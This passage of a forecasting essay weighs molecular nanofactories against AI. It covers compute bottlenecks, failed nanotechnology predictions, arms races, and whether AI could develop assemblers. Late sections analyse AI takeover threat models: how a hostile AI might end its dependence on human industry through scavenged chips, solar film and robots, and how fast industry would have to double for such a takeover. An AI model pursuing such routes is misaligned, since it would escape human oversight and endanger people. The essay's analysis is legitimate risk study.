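Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on whether small experiments predict results at large scale. The comparison between LSTMs and Transformers suggests that small experiments can mislead. A developer who tested only small models would have seen that the Transformer was the better design, but would have greatly underestimated it.

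If AI progress depends on large experiments, the computing that assemblers provide would help only if companies increased their research computing faster than the size of their largest models. A company that increased both a thousandfold could run no more full-scale experiments than before.

The acceleration at Anthropic is another test. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

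1. An AI system's abilities depend on its training computing multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. If *σ* is 1 and labour and experiments matter equally, research effort is the square root of labour times computing. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
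3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is probably about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well, although people are poor judges of their own productivity. Other evidence points to a smaller number. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model.

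If Cotra's first step is right, methods at Anthropic have been improving faster than the table's *σ* = 0.5 column allows without extra computing. Either labour can replace computing more easily than *σ* = 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's researchers also got much more computing for their experiments.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computing to match. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Ten times the labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 3.5, while ten times both labour and computing multiplies it by ten. Counting the added computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. METR's finding about training computing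 may not settle the matter, because experiments can draw on a separate budget. However, Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the figures that would test it are confidential.

A shortage of something nanocomputers don't provide could also slow research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and data as possible bottlenecks, alongside computing for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes technology that gets more AI research out of each unit of computing from technology that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Cheap computing would let a company run more copies of the same AI, but if the copies couldn't do certain essential tasks, the company would have to wait for its human staff to do them. It might avoid that wait by using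 the computing to train a more capable AI.

Computing on ordinary chips is also growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, rod logic's 1,500-fold to 3-million-fold advantage over the AI chips of 2025 equals roughly five to eleven years of growth, so assemblers would bring AI progress forward by about that long if computing is the bottleneck. They would save more time if shortages of power, memory or money slowed that growth first.

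## The dates predicted for nanofactories and how they have fared

Assemblers could speed up AI only if they arrived before ordinary chips caught up with them, so when they arrive matters as much as how well they perform. Forecasters expected the technology by 2010, 2015 or 2025, but nobody has built a nanofactory. The most detailed plan, from 2007, allowed five years for its first step, placing carbon on diamond. In 2026 CBN came close to that step by placing carbon on silicon. The people who refused to give a date, or expected a very long wait, have done better so far.

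### Forecasts that have come due

Drexler was wary of dates, but he sometimes offered a rough year. Ventura points out in *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026) that when Drexler and two co-authors asked in a 1991 book when molecular nanotechnology would arrive, they answered "No one knows". According to a database of predictions at Elon University, however, he told Wired in 1993 that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He said devices would shrink to the size of molecules, and a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket.

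The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would do 6 × 10¹⁶. The best graphics chips of 2015 managed about 7 × 10¹², with less precise numbers, so the forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 10,000. Even Blackwell Ultra reaches a quarter of the forecast speed, and it does so with four-bit numbers while drawing 1,400 watts. Drexler had extended a trend in chip-making, which continued but slowed down, and which was not evidence of how soon anyone would build an assembler.

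Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that Drexler had estimated in 1995 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2015. Yudkowsky suspected that progress had sped up since then, and guessed that it would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

In April 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, responded on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) to a claim by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that a singularity was less than ten years away. The Center declined to judge Lenat's claim but felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. It cited progress in related technologies and its own study of the theory, though theory is a better guide to whether a machine would work than to how long people will take to build it. Both deadlines passed in 2015 with neither a singularity nor a nanofactory.

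Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology slightly before human-level AI: "around 2025 for nanotechnology, around 2029 for strong AI" (quoted in *Kurzweil Can See the Future*, 2014). He based this on the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he also predicted intelligent nanorobots throughout people's bodies and brains. His AI date is still open and looks far more plausible than it did in 2005, but his nanotechnology date has failed. His later book *The Singularity Is Nearer* puts the brain robots in the 2030s, according to a review in Business Standard.

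The same law's predictions were probably more accurate for AI because computing had decades of measured improvement, paid for by people who bought each new generation of chips. Atomic construction had no such record to extrapolate from. IBM arranged 35 loosely held atoms in 1989, and CBN's largest pattern in 2026 has 18 carbon atoms, though these are firmly bonded.

### Freitas's plan and the attempt on diamond

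In a 2007 interview with the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas estimated that an ideal programme would produce a simple desktop nanofactory in year 16, at a total cost of about $900 million. It would spend $1–5 million a year for the first five years, $20–50 million a year for the next six, and about $100 million a year after that.

The first milestone was to use a microscope in a vacuum to place carbon at chosen points on a diamond surface and build very simple diamond structures. Freitas thought this would take about $5 million and five years if there were no major technical problems, and he did not expect the method to be very reliable at first. He warned that the whole project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much if it was poorly focused.

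The plan relied on calculated chemistry and had no experiment to support it. Freitas and Merkle had founded the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers, and spent three years computing how tools could build diamond. According to the Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the finished set had nine tools and 65 reaction sequences, including those for making and recharging the tools.

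In October 2008, a five-year program of experiments received $3 million. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, ran the experiments. The Nanofactory Collaboration traces them to discussions between him and Freitas that began in January 2005. Moriarty was at first a critic of the proposals and had called even their simplest reaction nearly impossible in practice.

His group gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurry images. On silicon, an operator can restore a damaged needle by pressing it gently into the surface, which leaves silicon at its tip. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the needle to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating and cooling. The group switched to silicon and had much more success, using the needle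 to operate a tiny mechanical switch made of surface atoms.

Freitas's first milestone therefore had a reasonable test, with more than half the money he had asked for and about the right amount of time. It failed because the researchers couldn't see the diamond well enough to work on it, a problem that calculations of chemical reactions could not reveal.

CBN's carbon transfers come close to the milestone, 19 years after the interview, but the carbon sits on silicon, and nobody has yet used the method to build even a small piece of diamond. The Foresight Institute's *Robert A. Freitas Jr* lists Freitas as chief executive of Nanofactory Corporation and Nanofactory CBN.

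If CBN's work counts as the end of the first phase, the remaining 11 years of the plan would run to 2037, or to about 2068 if they overran as badly as the first five. Neither date is a good forecast. The 2068 date looks too late because the first phase had little money for most of its 19 years, but it also looks optimistic because the later phases are much harder.

### The cautious assessments

The US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 at Congress's request. It found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. But the council did not trust the calculations as a guide to real factories, whose speeds, error rates and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments that could test the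 theory. In 2007 the US military research agency DARPA invited proposals for making tiny wires and tubes with microscope tips. That year the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle also published a roadmap covering both microscope tips and biological molecules.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell notes that on this subject the society cited only the correspondence between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist.

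The council's judgement has held up best. Twenty years later, CBN has measured error rates for a handful of reactions, but no one has measured how fast or efficient a molecular factory would be.

GiveWell interviewed five specialists for its own review. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix thought that a form of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought it was further away. The decade ended without the investment or the agreement, so the forecast was never really tested. However, Phoenix's organisation had already given the same ten-year estimate in 2005.

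In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin (2022) considers any technology that builds a wide range of high-performance products from small molecules. It must cost no more than $1,000 per kilogram and make its own weight in products within three days. Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives a 20 to 70 percent chance that such a technology is possible, and a median arrival date of 2110 if it is.

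The chance of its arriving by 2040 is 4 to 5 percent, in two parts:

- There is a 1 to 2 percent chance that it arrives without transformative AI coming first, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
- There is a 3 percent chance that it arrives after such AI. Snodin multiplies a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 percent chance that the nanotechnology is possible and a 40 percent chance that it follows in time.

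Snodin calls these numbers "very made up", and the 16 percent now looks much too low. Others have been more pessimistic. Hanson guessed in 2013 that something similar would take 100 to 300 years. One of Snodin's readers put the chance by 2040 below one in 10,000, because it would take several breakthroughs in sequence and nobody has a commercial reason to pay for them. Snodin replied that such confidence is hard to justify, since about one prediction in ten fails because an assumption that seemed certain turns out to be wrong.

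A computational physicist who surveyed the diamond research in 2023 described it as fairly dead. At the pace of research at the time, the physicist expected nanofactories to take at least 60 years, if they ever came. CBN's papers have since changed some of the survey's conclusions:

- **Placing carbon.** The survey concluded that putting a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. CBN now does this routinely on silicon.
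- **Letting go.** The survey doubted that a tool would leave its carbon behind, because pulling the carbon back off the surface took less energy. In one early simulation, a germanium-based tool failed four times out of five. CBN's germanium-based tool nearly always lets go on hydrogen-covered silicon, though only about half the time on bare silicon.
- **Building upwards.** Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. CBN's stacked carbon pairs are a first step, but most people would not call them a three-dimensional part.

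Other points in the survey still stand. Calculations showed that two loaded tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could tear hydrogen off its neighbour. CBN avoids this by spacing its tools widely, but a nanofactory would have to pack them closely. The survey also omitted a project already under way at CBN's parent company, Canadian Bank Note, which Snodin had listed the year before. A forecast based on published research can easily be wrong when the main project is private.

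The table compares the forecasts with the position in December 2026.

| Forecaster and year | What they expected | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecule-sized devices and a million supercomputers in a pocket | Around 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology | By 2010 | Wrong |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2005 | General-purpose molecular manufacturing "likely" | By April 2015 | Wrong |
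| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology | Around 2025 | Wrong |
| Freitas, 2007 | Carbon placed on diamond | Five years after funding | Not achieved; carbon placed on silicon in 2026 |
| Freitas, 2007 | Desktop nanofactory | Year 16 of a $900 million programme | Nobody funded the full programme |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015 | Powerful molecular manufacturing, given enough investment | Possibly by 2025 | Not tested |
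| Snodin, 2022 | 4–5% chance of advanced nanotechnology | By 2040 | Open |

All four unconditional forecasts were too early. They came from a small group of people who read one another's work, so their failures are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. They are still a good reason to distrust any new date based only on theory.

### Why it has taken so long

In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones sorts the explanations into political, practical and conceptual ones.

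The political explanation is that established scientists blocked the work. The Foresight Institute says Drexler's vision helped to launch the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main US funding programme. Smalley, the programme's leading scientific spokesman, then feared that public alarm about dangerous nanotechnology would threaten its funding. The programme defined nanotechnology as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which included much research on materials and chemistry. By 2015 its budget was more than $1.5 billion a year, but GiveWell found no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing.

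Jones doubts that politics can explain the delay. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a scientific career, and that arguments in America did not stop other countries from pursuing the technology. He asks why China hasn't developed molecular nanotechnology if it were easy.

This is a good argument against a successful blockade, but a weaker one against a lack of money. The Nanofactory Collaboration values its members' total contribution of time and equipment at about $200,000 a year until 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. The US programme's 2015 budget was almost 2,000 times the larger figure. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, had total revenue of $2,194 in 2013. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists three detailed research plans that they wrote between 2008 and 2010 but did not release until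 2025.

The practical explanation is that the work is very hard, and Moriarty's ten months on diamond are the clearest evidence of this. Snodin's pessimistic reader adds that the best nanotube bearings seem to have at least ten times the friction Drexler calculated.

Jones's conceptual explanation is that Drexler learned the wrong lesson from biology. Research that copies the soft machinery of cells has done well, producing molecular motors, folded DNA structures and the particles that carry messenger RNA in covid vaccines, but none of these is a general-purpose factory either. CBN's experiments also count against this explanation, because they succeeded by holding stiff objects in exact positions in a cold vacuum, much as Drexler proposed.

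Difficulty and lack of money probably reinforced each other. The first steps towards a nanofactory produce almost nothing that anyone would buy, as Snodin points out, so companies have little reason to pay for them. When diamond proved unworkable, there was no well-funded second team to try another surface or another kind of microscope. CBN eventually tried both and succeeded. This suggests that more money in 2008 could have brought the first milestone forward by some years, but it is much weaker evidence that money would have produced a nanofactory by now.

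### Where the money goes now

In 2022 Snodin guessed that $10–100 million a year was being spent on work fairly well targeted at advanced nanotechnology. Most of it went to Canadian Bank Note's project and to Zyvex, a Texas company that also works with scanning probes. Canadian Bank Note has also had support from the Canadian government. Even the low end of Snodin's range is more than ten times what the Nanofactory Collaboration had, and at least twice the $1–5 million a year that Freitas wanted for his first phase. But the low end is far below the $100 million a year he wanted for the last phase.

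Snodin did not think scanning probes were the most promising route. Drexler and Jones also preferred to start from biological molecules, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about probes. However, Snodin thought that if the technical problems proved easier than they seemed, the most likely reason would be unexpectedly quick progress with probes. CBN's results are a modest surprise of that kind.

Investors will pay much more for small machines that companies can sell soon. Atomic Machines, a San Francisco Bay Area company, announced in October 2026 that it had raised $250 million (Popa, 2026, *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*). Its system builds machines with moving parts directly from computer code, without moulds or masks. The first product is a power switch for AI data centres that opens in 50 millionths of a second. The founder, Jeff Holden, compares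 the system to a ribosome.

Despite its name, the company does not place atoms. Its smallest features are a few micrometres across, and a cube of diamond just one micrometre wide contains about 176 billion atoms. The $250 million would have paid for Freitas's first phase at least ten times over. Money is available for programmable manufacturing, but it goes to products that don't need atomic precision.

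### What still has to happen

The Nanofactory Collaboration lists four abilities that a nanofactory needs: building diamond-like parts by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts under computer control, doing both on millions of production lines at once, and designing the machinery. The table breaks these down into steps.

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build a solid block of carbon | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms, and chains of four |
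| Work at room temperature | Carbon placed at 4 kelvin |
| Reload tools after use | Each tool molecule works once |
| Make a moving part, such as a bearing | Designs and simulations |
| Join parts into a working mechanism | Designs and simulations |
| Run many tools at the same time | One operation at a time under a microscope |
| Make every part of another such machine | Designs |
| Combine the machines into a reliable factory | Designs |

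Drexler's 1986 assembler would contain up to a billion atoms, more than 50 million times as many as CBN's largest pattern. The steps may also take different amounts of time. A tool that reloads itself could speed up every later step, while a problem like the one with diamond could delay any step for years.

Freitas was "very skeptical" of Phoenix's idea that a working assembler could lead to a full nanofactory within weeks or months. Unlike an assembler working alone, a factory has to coordinate trillions of units, supply them with materials, energy and instructions, route work around dead production lines, and deal with rejected parts. Engineers would have to design, build, test and rework all of this. In his experience, many reactions that looked plausible failed on closer inspection, and he expected the later stages to be just as awkward.

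Although one of the people most committed to building nanofactories, he also did not expect the first one to change the world at once. He thought early ones would be unreliable and expensive, need a lot of supervision and make only a few kinds of product. Costs would take perhaps one or two decades to fall to about a dollar per kilogram, the lowest price he expected once taxes, insurance and licence fees were included. This is much slower change than would follow if the machines doubled in number every few hours.

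Progress would probably be visible well in advance. The specialists GiveWell interviewed thought a sudden leap would be very unlikely to surprise close observers of the field, unless a government ran a secret project. Snodin also expects many years of obvious development by companies and universities working openly. The first moving part made by mechanosynthesis would be a much stronger warning than another flat pattern of atoms, and a tool that could make and reload its own replacements would be a stronger warning still.

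## How the forecast changes with the technology that comes first

AI will probably come before assemblers, and if it does, assemblers will hardly affect when a takeoff starts. On current forecasts, the chance that assemblers come first is between one in six and one in a thousand. The order matters more for what happens after it starts. Factories that supply themselves could make races between countries unstable, and they could free an AI from depending on chips that people make.

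### Two triggers and one date

Here is an invented example. Suppose that AI able to start a takeoff has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and that assemblers have a 1 percent chance. Treat these as constant rates, *a* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.01 a year. The chance that neither has arrived after *t* years is then

e^(−(*a* + *m*)*t*)

The chance that assemblers come first is *m* / (*a* + *m*), which is one in eleven. The median date for whichever comes first is ln 2 / (*a* + *m*), or 6.3 years from now. Ruling out assemblers would move the median to 6.9 years, a delay of less than eight months, while ruling out AI of this kind would move it to 69 years.

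Each technology's rate has to describe how soon it would arrive if the other never did. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives dates of this kind, labelled "current rate, no singularity". It puts nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. If those dates are medians and the rates are constant, assemblers had about a two in three chance of arriving before AI.

Forecast timelines for AI are now much shorter. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. That chance implies a rate of about 0.95 a year. The researcher Ege Erdil was much more cautious in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, giving a median of 2040 for full automation, or a rate of about 0.05 a year.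 For assemblers, Snodin's 1 to 2 percent chance that they arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first implies a rate of about 0.001 a year.

| Forecast for AI | Rate per year | Chance that assemblers come first, at 1% a year | The same, at 0.1% a year | Delay to the median if assemblers are impossible (from 1% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 0.05 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 52 | 2.2 years |
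| Invented example | 0.10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 | 8 months |
| Legg | 0.95 | 1 in 96 | 1 in 950 | 3 days |

Legg's row probably makes AI look too close. Minimal AGI means a machine that can do the mental work people typically do, which falls short of Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence. If a takeoff came five years after minimal AGI, the 1 in 96 would become about 1 in 17.

Assuming constant rates also overstates the chance that assemblers come first, because several steps still separate today's experiments from a working machine. In the invented example, ruling out assemblers for the next ten years would lower that chance from one in eleven to one in thirty.

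### Whether a factory that supplies itself could outrun the world

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a blog about whether a small group could pull far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Most are about AI, but Yudkowsky used nanofactories as a simpler case.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both started from the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to repeatedly use its tools to build better tools, but it lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson thought this was normal, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky blamed the team's dependence on outside suppliers. It had to buy chips and electricity, so nothing it invented could make either better or cheaper.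 A nanofactory that made its own parts and solar cells would carry out every step of the loop itself, and every improvement would speed up the next.

Yudkowsky guessed that if somebody sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because nobody there could build the chip plants behind it. A nanofactory with a library of finished designs might be enough. He also considered a laboratory that makes a battery 50 percent better. Today that would change little at first, because somebody must still build a plant to make the battery. If every country had nanofactories, rivals might have only minutes before the country that invented the battery had it in all of its weapons.

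He then made a good case against his own worry. Weapons would still be hard to design, and self-copying would develop in stages. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials, others would have machines that could do so from purified chemicals, and everyone would still have nuclear missiles. He was therefore willing to believe that capabilities would rise gradually, without giving anyone a sudden advantage. He still thought that arms races would become less stable as factories bought less from outside, even if all the competitors started level.

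The advantage of a head start depends on the doubling time. With Phoenix's half-day copying time and purchased power, a group one week ahead of its nearest rival is 14 doublings ahead and has about 16,000 times as many factories. If the factories have to build their own solar film and double every 15 days, a one-week lead gives only 38 percent more factories. For robots that double in a year, it gives about 1 percent more robots.

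*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency. Human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and the worldwide division of labour is recent and hard to picture. Futurists therefore imagine space colonies, thinking machines and "genie" factories that need almost nothing from anyone else. Hanson accepted that these are physically possible but doubted that people would choose them, because isolated groups improve more slowly than groups that trade.

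He also estimated the gain. Manufacturing took about 15 percent of the economy's spending, and the machinery and buildings used for it took about 5 percent. Nanotechnology by itself could be expected to make only the machinery cheap. If that 5 percent became free, the same income would buy about 5 percent more. If all manufacturing except raw materials and design became free, it would buy at most about 18 percent more. These figures understate the benefit because they leave out products that nobody can make today and the extra uses people find for things that become cheap, but they are still a reason to doubt that cheap factories alone would transform an economy.

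One device would have to handle quality control, waste and error recovery as well as placing atoms to get the larger gain. Hanson thought this would take far better AI than existed at the time. If he is right, the two triggers are not independent, because a group that built a fully automatic nanofactory would already have advanced AI. Phoenix's design avoids some of the need for better AI by giving thousands of identical machines the same fixed instructions. That may be enough to copy a working factory, but finding out why one has stopped working is much harder to automate.

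In *Whither Manufacturing?*, his second reply, from December 2008, Hanson argues that production does not always become more local. Larger chemical plants cost less per unit of output, because a tank's output grows with its volume while its cost grows with its surface, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. This part of the argument applies poorly to nanofactories like Merkle's, because many small ones outproduce one large one of the same total weight.

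Hanson's argument about specialisation is stronger. Hall, who is much more hopeful about nanofactories, expects early ones to make almost anything except the programmable machinery that places atoms. He cites Adam Smith's account of pin-making in the Foresight Institute post on limited, expensive nanofactories to argue that simple machines that each do one job are cheaper and much faster. But Hall's specialised machines can all sit inside one factory, so specialisation doesn't always require trade with strangers.

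Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their debate suggests. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson grants that fast self-copying could give the first company or country to achieve it a large, sudden and destabilising advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on how much production cost just before, and its suddenness on the copying time, the leader's head start and the supply of designs worth building. Yudkowsky's gradual case depends on much the same factors. Early nanofactories would need purified chemicals, coolant and power from outside, which fits Hanson's picture of trading partners. Yudkowsky's unstable world would begin only once factories could also make those supplies, and do so within days.

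### Arms races

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997), then at the University of Maryland, examined what such factories would mean for war. He expected a race to begin once assemblers looked about five years away, but he did not expect one country to win by a wide margin. Developing assemblers a few years early would cost far more than developing them a little late, so even countries that couldn't afford a crash programme might not be far behind.

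The dangerous period would come when several countries had the technology. Gubrud assumed that machines might copy themselves in 15 minutes and fill an arsenal in about a day. Each generation of copying that a country missed would roughly halve its forces relative to its rival's, and an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. A country that saw its neighbour start copying would have to start immediately too, and might attack if it had already fallen behind.

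He thought the resulting large forces would be unstable too, especially at sea and in orbit, where no border separates them. An attacker could order every machine to fire at the same moment, while the defender's warning could travel no faster than light. As the forces grew, opposing machines would be closer together, and the first shots would do more damage before anyone could respond. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack for a while, but cheap shelters and interceptors would weaken that deterrent, which would give countries another reason to race.

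Limited energy weakens the part of this argument about lost generations. If a country used a tenth of the world's energy to build weapons, at Phoenix's figure of 500 megajoules per kilogram, it could make about 300,000 tonnes a day, the weight of three large aircraft carriers. Once it had enough factories to use all that energy, more doublings would not raise output, and a rival that started a day late would be a day's output behind instead of hopelessly outnumbered. Three aircraft carriers a day is still an alarming rate, so the energy limit weakens Gubrud's two-to-one rule more than his fear of a very fast build-up.

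In his abstract, he applies the same warning to any arms industry fully automated by advanced AI. With ordinary robots the race would be slower, because a week's delay would leave a country only slightly behind. Countries would have months or years to notice a build-up and negotiate, though they might use the time to build weapons.

### The argument for hurrying AI

Yudkowsky once concluded from the danger of assemblers that AI should be built first. In a mailing-list exchange in late 1998, he said his aim was "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He thought trying to slow nanotechnology down would only hand it to worse people. In a plan he wrote the following year, he called AI the best candidate for creating a singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He aimed to have a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He argued that money and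 programmers could speed up AI, whereas uploading was too far off to arrive before nanotechnology.

The plan also covered the case in which he lost. It called for people to design survival stations in space before military nanotechnology arrived, so that somebody would survive a war. It also called for them to write a brute-force AI in advance and run it as soon as nanocomputers existed, which would leave little time between the first assemblers and the singularity. He expected nanotechnological weapons to come before medical machines that could work inside the brain, so improving human minds seemed too slow.

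Billy Brown, who answered him on the mailing list, did not believe in the deadline. Brown wrote that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so people would progress in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He also preferred a singularity brought about by many roughly equal parties, who could keep one another in check, to one that gave a single being unlimited power.

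By Yudkowsky's own dates, hurrying AI enough to move its median arrival from 2020 to 2005 would still have left about a one in three chance that nanotechnology came first. The deadline then turned out to be wrong, so the argument for hurrying failed. In the invented example, doubling AI's rate would cut the chance that assemblers come first from 9 to 5 percent, but it would also halve the median time left to make AI safe, from seven years to three and a half. Hurrying therefore looks like a mistake unless assemblers are far more dangerous than AI.

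### Whether AI could develop assemblers quickly

If AI comes first, the forecast depends on how soon it could build assemblers. Yudkowsky has used "diamondoid bacteria" to illustrate how a superintelligence might build its own industry surprisingly quickly. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal complains that the phrase sounds like an established scientific term but isn't one. A 2023 survey by titotal described the diamond research as fairly dead. The replies to titotal's writing on AI and nanotechnology discuss in more detail what simulation can do.

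Someone who runs a molecular nanotechnology company replied that, in their experience, existing chemistry software is nowhere near precise enough to find the movements that reliably make the right bonds on diamond. Accurate methods need computation that grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the system multiplies the computation by 128. The person also said that nobody writes programs for such methods, which is an overstatement, since chemists routinely use one of them on small molecules. But the scaling is a serious obstacle, and better computers help little. A thousand times as much computing would handle a system only 2.7 times as large. Even a 3-million-fold gain, the most that rod logic might offer over today's AI chips, would handle one only about eight times as large.

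Methods that need less computation scale much better, but their errors can exceed the energy differences that decide which bond breaks. CBN ran into this problem with its first tool. The calculated energy gap between the competing bonds was smaller than the 0.04-electronvolt margin of error that chemists usually accept as good, and the calculations were wrong about which bond would break.

An AI might learn shortcuts instead of solving the equations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did this very successfully, but it learned from a public database of measured structures, which now holds hundreds of thousands. Nobody has a similar collection for diamond machinery. CBN has results from several hundred reactions and keeps its data private, so the company is probably better placed to start than any outside AI.

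Another participant in the discussion answered that a superintelligence would not need to predict everything. It could use only structures with simple chemistry, prepare designs for several possible outcomes, or ask a laboratory for the most useful measurement. CBN's redesigned tool supports this, since its calculated gap was about ten times as wide and it had no failures. A designer who uses only reactions with wide margins can rely on rough calculations, if those reactions are enough to build a whole machine.

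A third participant imagined 10,000 of the best scientists thinking for a billion years, with 10³⁰ computing operations but no useful experiments, and guessed that they had about a 40 percent chance of success. The head of the nanotechnology company said they had no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back. That comparison is too harsh, because the scientists could start from the known equations that govern chemistry. But they would have far more time than any AI likely to exist soon, so their success would be weak evidence about the next decade.

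Experiments look like the tighter limit. Suppose, as another invented example, that developing an assembler takes 1,000 rounds of trial and redesign, each requiring a day at the instrument and a week of thinking. People would need 22 years. An AI that thought instantly would still need 2.7 years. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only a quarter of the rounds, it would take about eight months. More instruments would help only with rounds that don't depend on one another's results.

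AI-run laboratories are also beginning to reduce the time experiments take at the instrument, though at Oak Ridge a person still had to repair the needle. In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran for 17 days while software chose recipes and robots mixed and heated powders. Its team reported making roughly two-thirds of the compounds it had aimed for, but other chemists disputed whether any were new. Automating the experiments turned out to be easier than identifying what they had produced. CBN has the same difficulty when it infers structures from microscope images.

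An AI could also start from biology, as Drexler and Jones preferred. Companies already make proteins to order, researchers can test thousands at a time, and good data exist. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked why taking over the world should need more than a few mail-ordered proteins, given that ribosomes are already fairly general factories. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence in a machine that had not yet visibly done anything else. Early progress would probably be faster by the biological route, but its first machines would be soft and wet, and somebody would still have to get from those to stiff ones.

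AI should help soonest with mechanical design, because gears and bearings can be large and slow enough that no bonds break, and simulations that need much less computing power then work well. Even with very capable AI, a few years of experiments seems more likely than a few weeks. Forecasters expected a handful of poorly funded people to take decades, but that seems too long if thousands of AI researchers take up the problem.

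### What an AI depends on until then

Until self-supplying factories exist, an AI needs people to make its chips and keep the power on. A hostile AI that could not survive without human industry would have a reason to bargain or wait, and its developers would have more time to catch it. They might have almost no time if it could build a replacement for that industry in a few weeks.

People who study AI takeover disagree about how strong this dependence is. One side argues that power grids would fail within days or weeks after people stopped running them, and that chips and robots would fail soon after. The other imagines a single AI as capable as an outstanding scientist, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The AI could collect existing chips and panels, many of which last for decades, and build more robots from scrap. Later it could make new chips using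 electron beams, which is far slower than today's process but much simpler to set up.

A solar panel could replace the failing grid, but it would have to be large. One Blackwell Ultra chip draws 1,400 watts, which would take about 35 square metres of Binder's film, plus batteries for the night. The larger assumption is that such a capable AI fits on one chip. If it needs thousands, it also needs a data centre's cooling, network and repair crew, and a few robots could not keep the data centre running.

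Like assemblers, ordinary robots able to run every factory would end this dependence, but they would take longer. One participant in these discussions calculated that an AI takeover lasting 90 days would require industry to double in less than a week. Rules offer little protection at that speed. If nine of ten equally rich blocs restricted AI and the tenth did not, the tenth would need 3.3 doublings to match what all ten together had at the start. That would take 23 days at one doubling a week. With robots that double once a year, it would take more than three years, and the other nine would have time to respond.

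### The three orders compared

Omohundro expected each technology to lead to the other within a few years, so the two might also arrive almost together.

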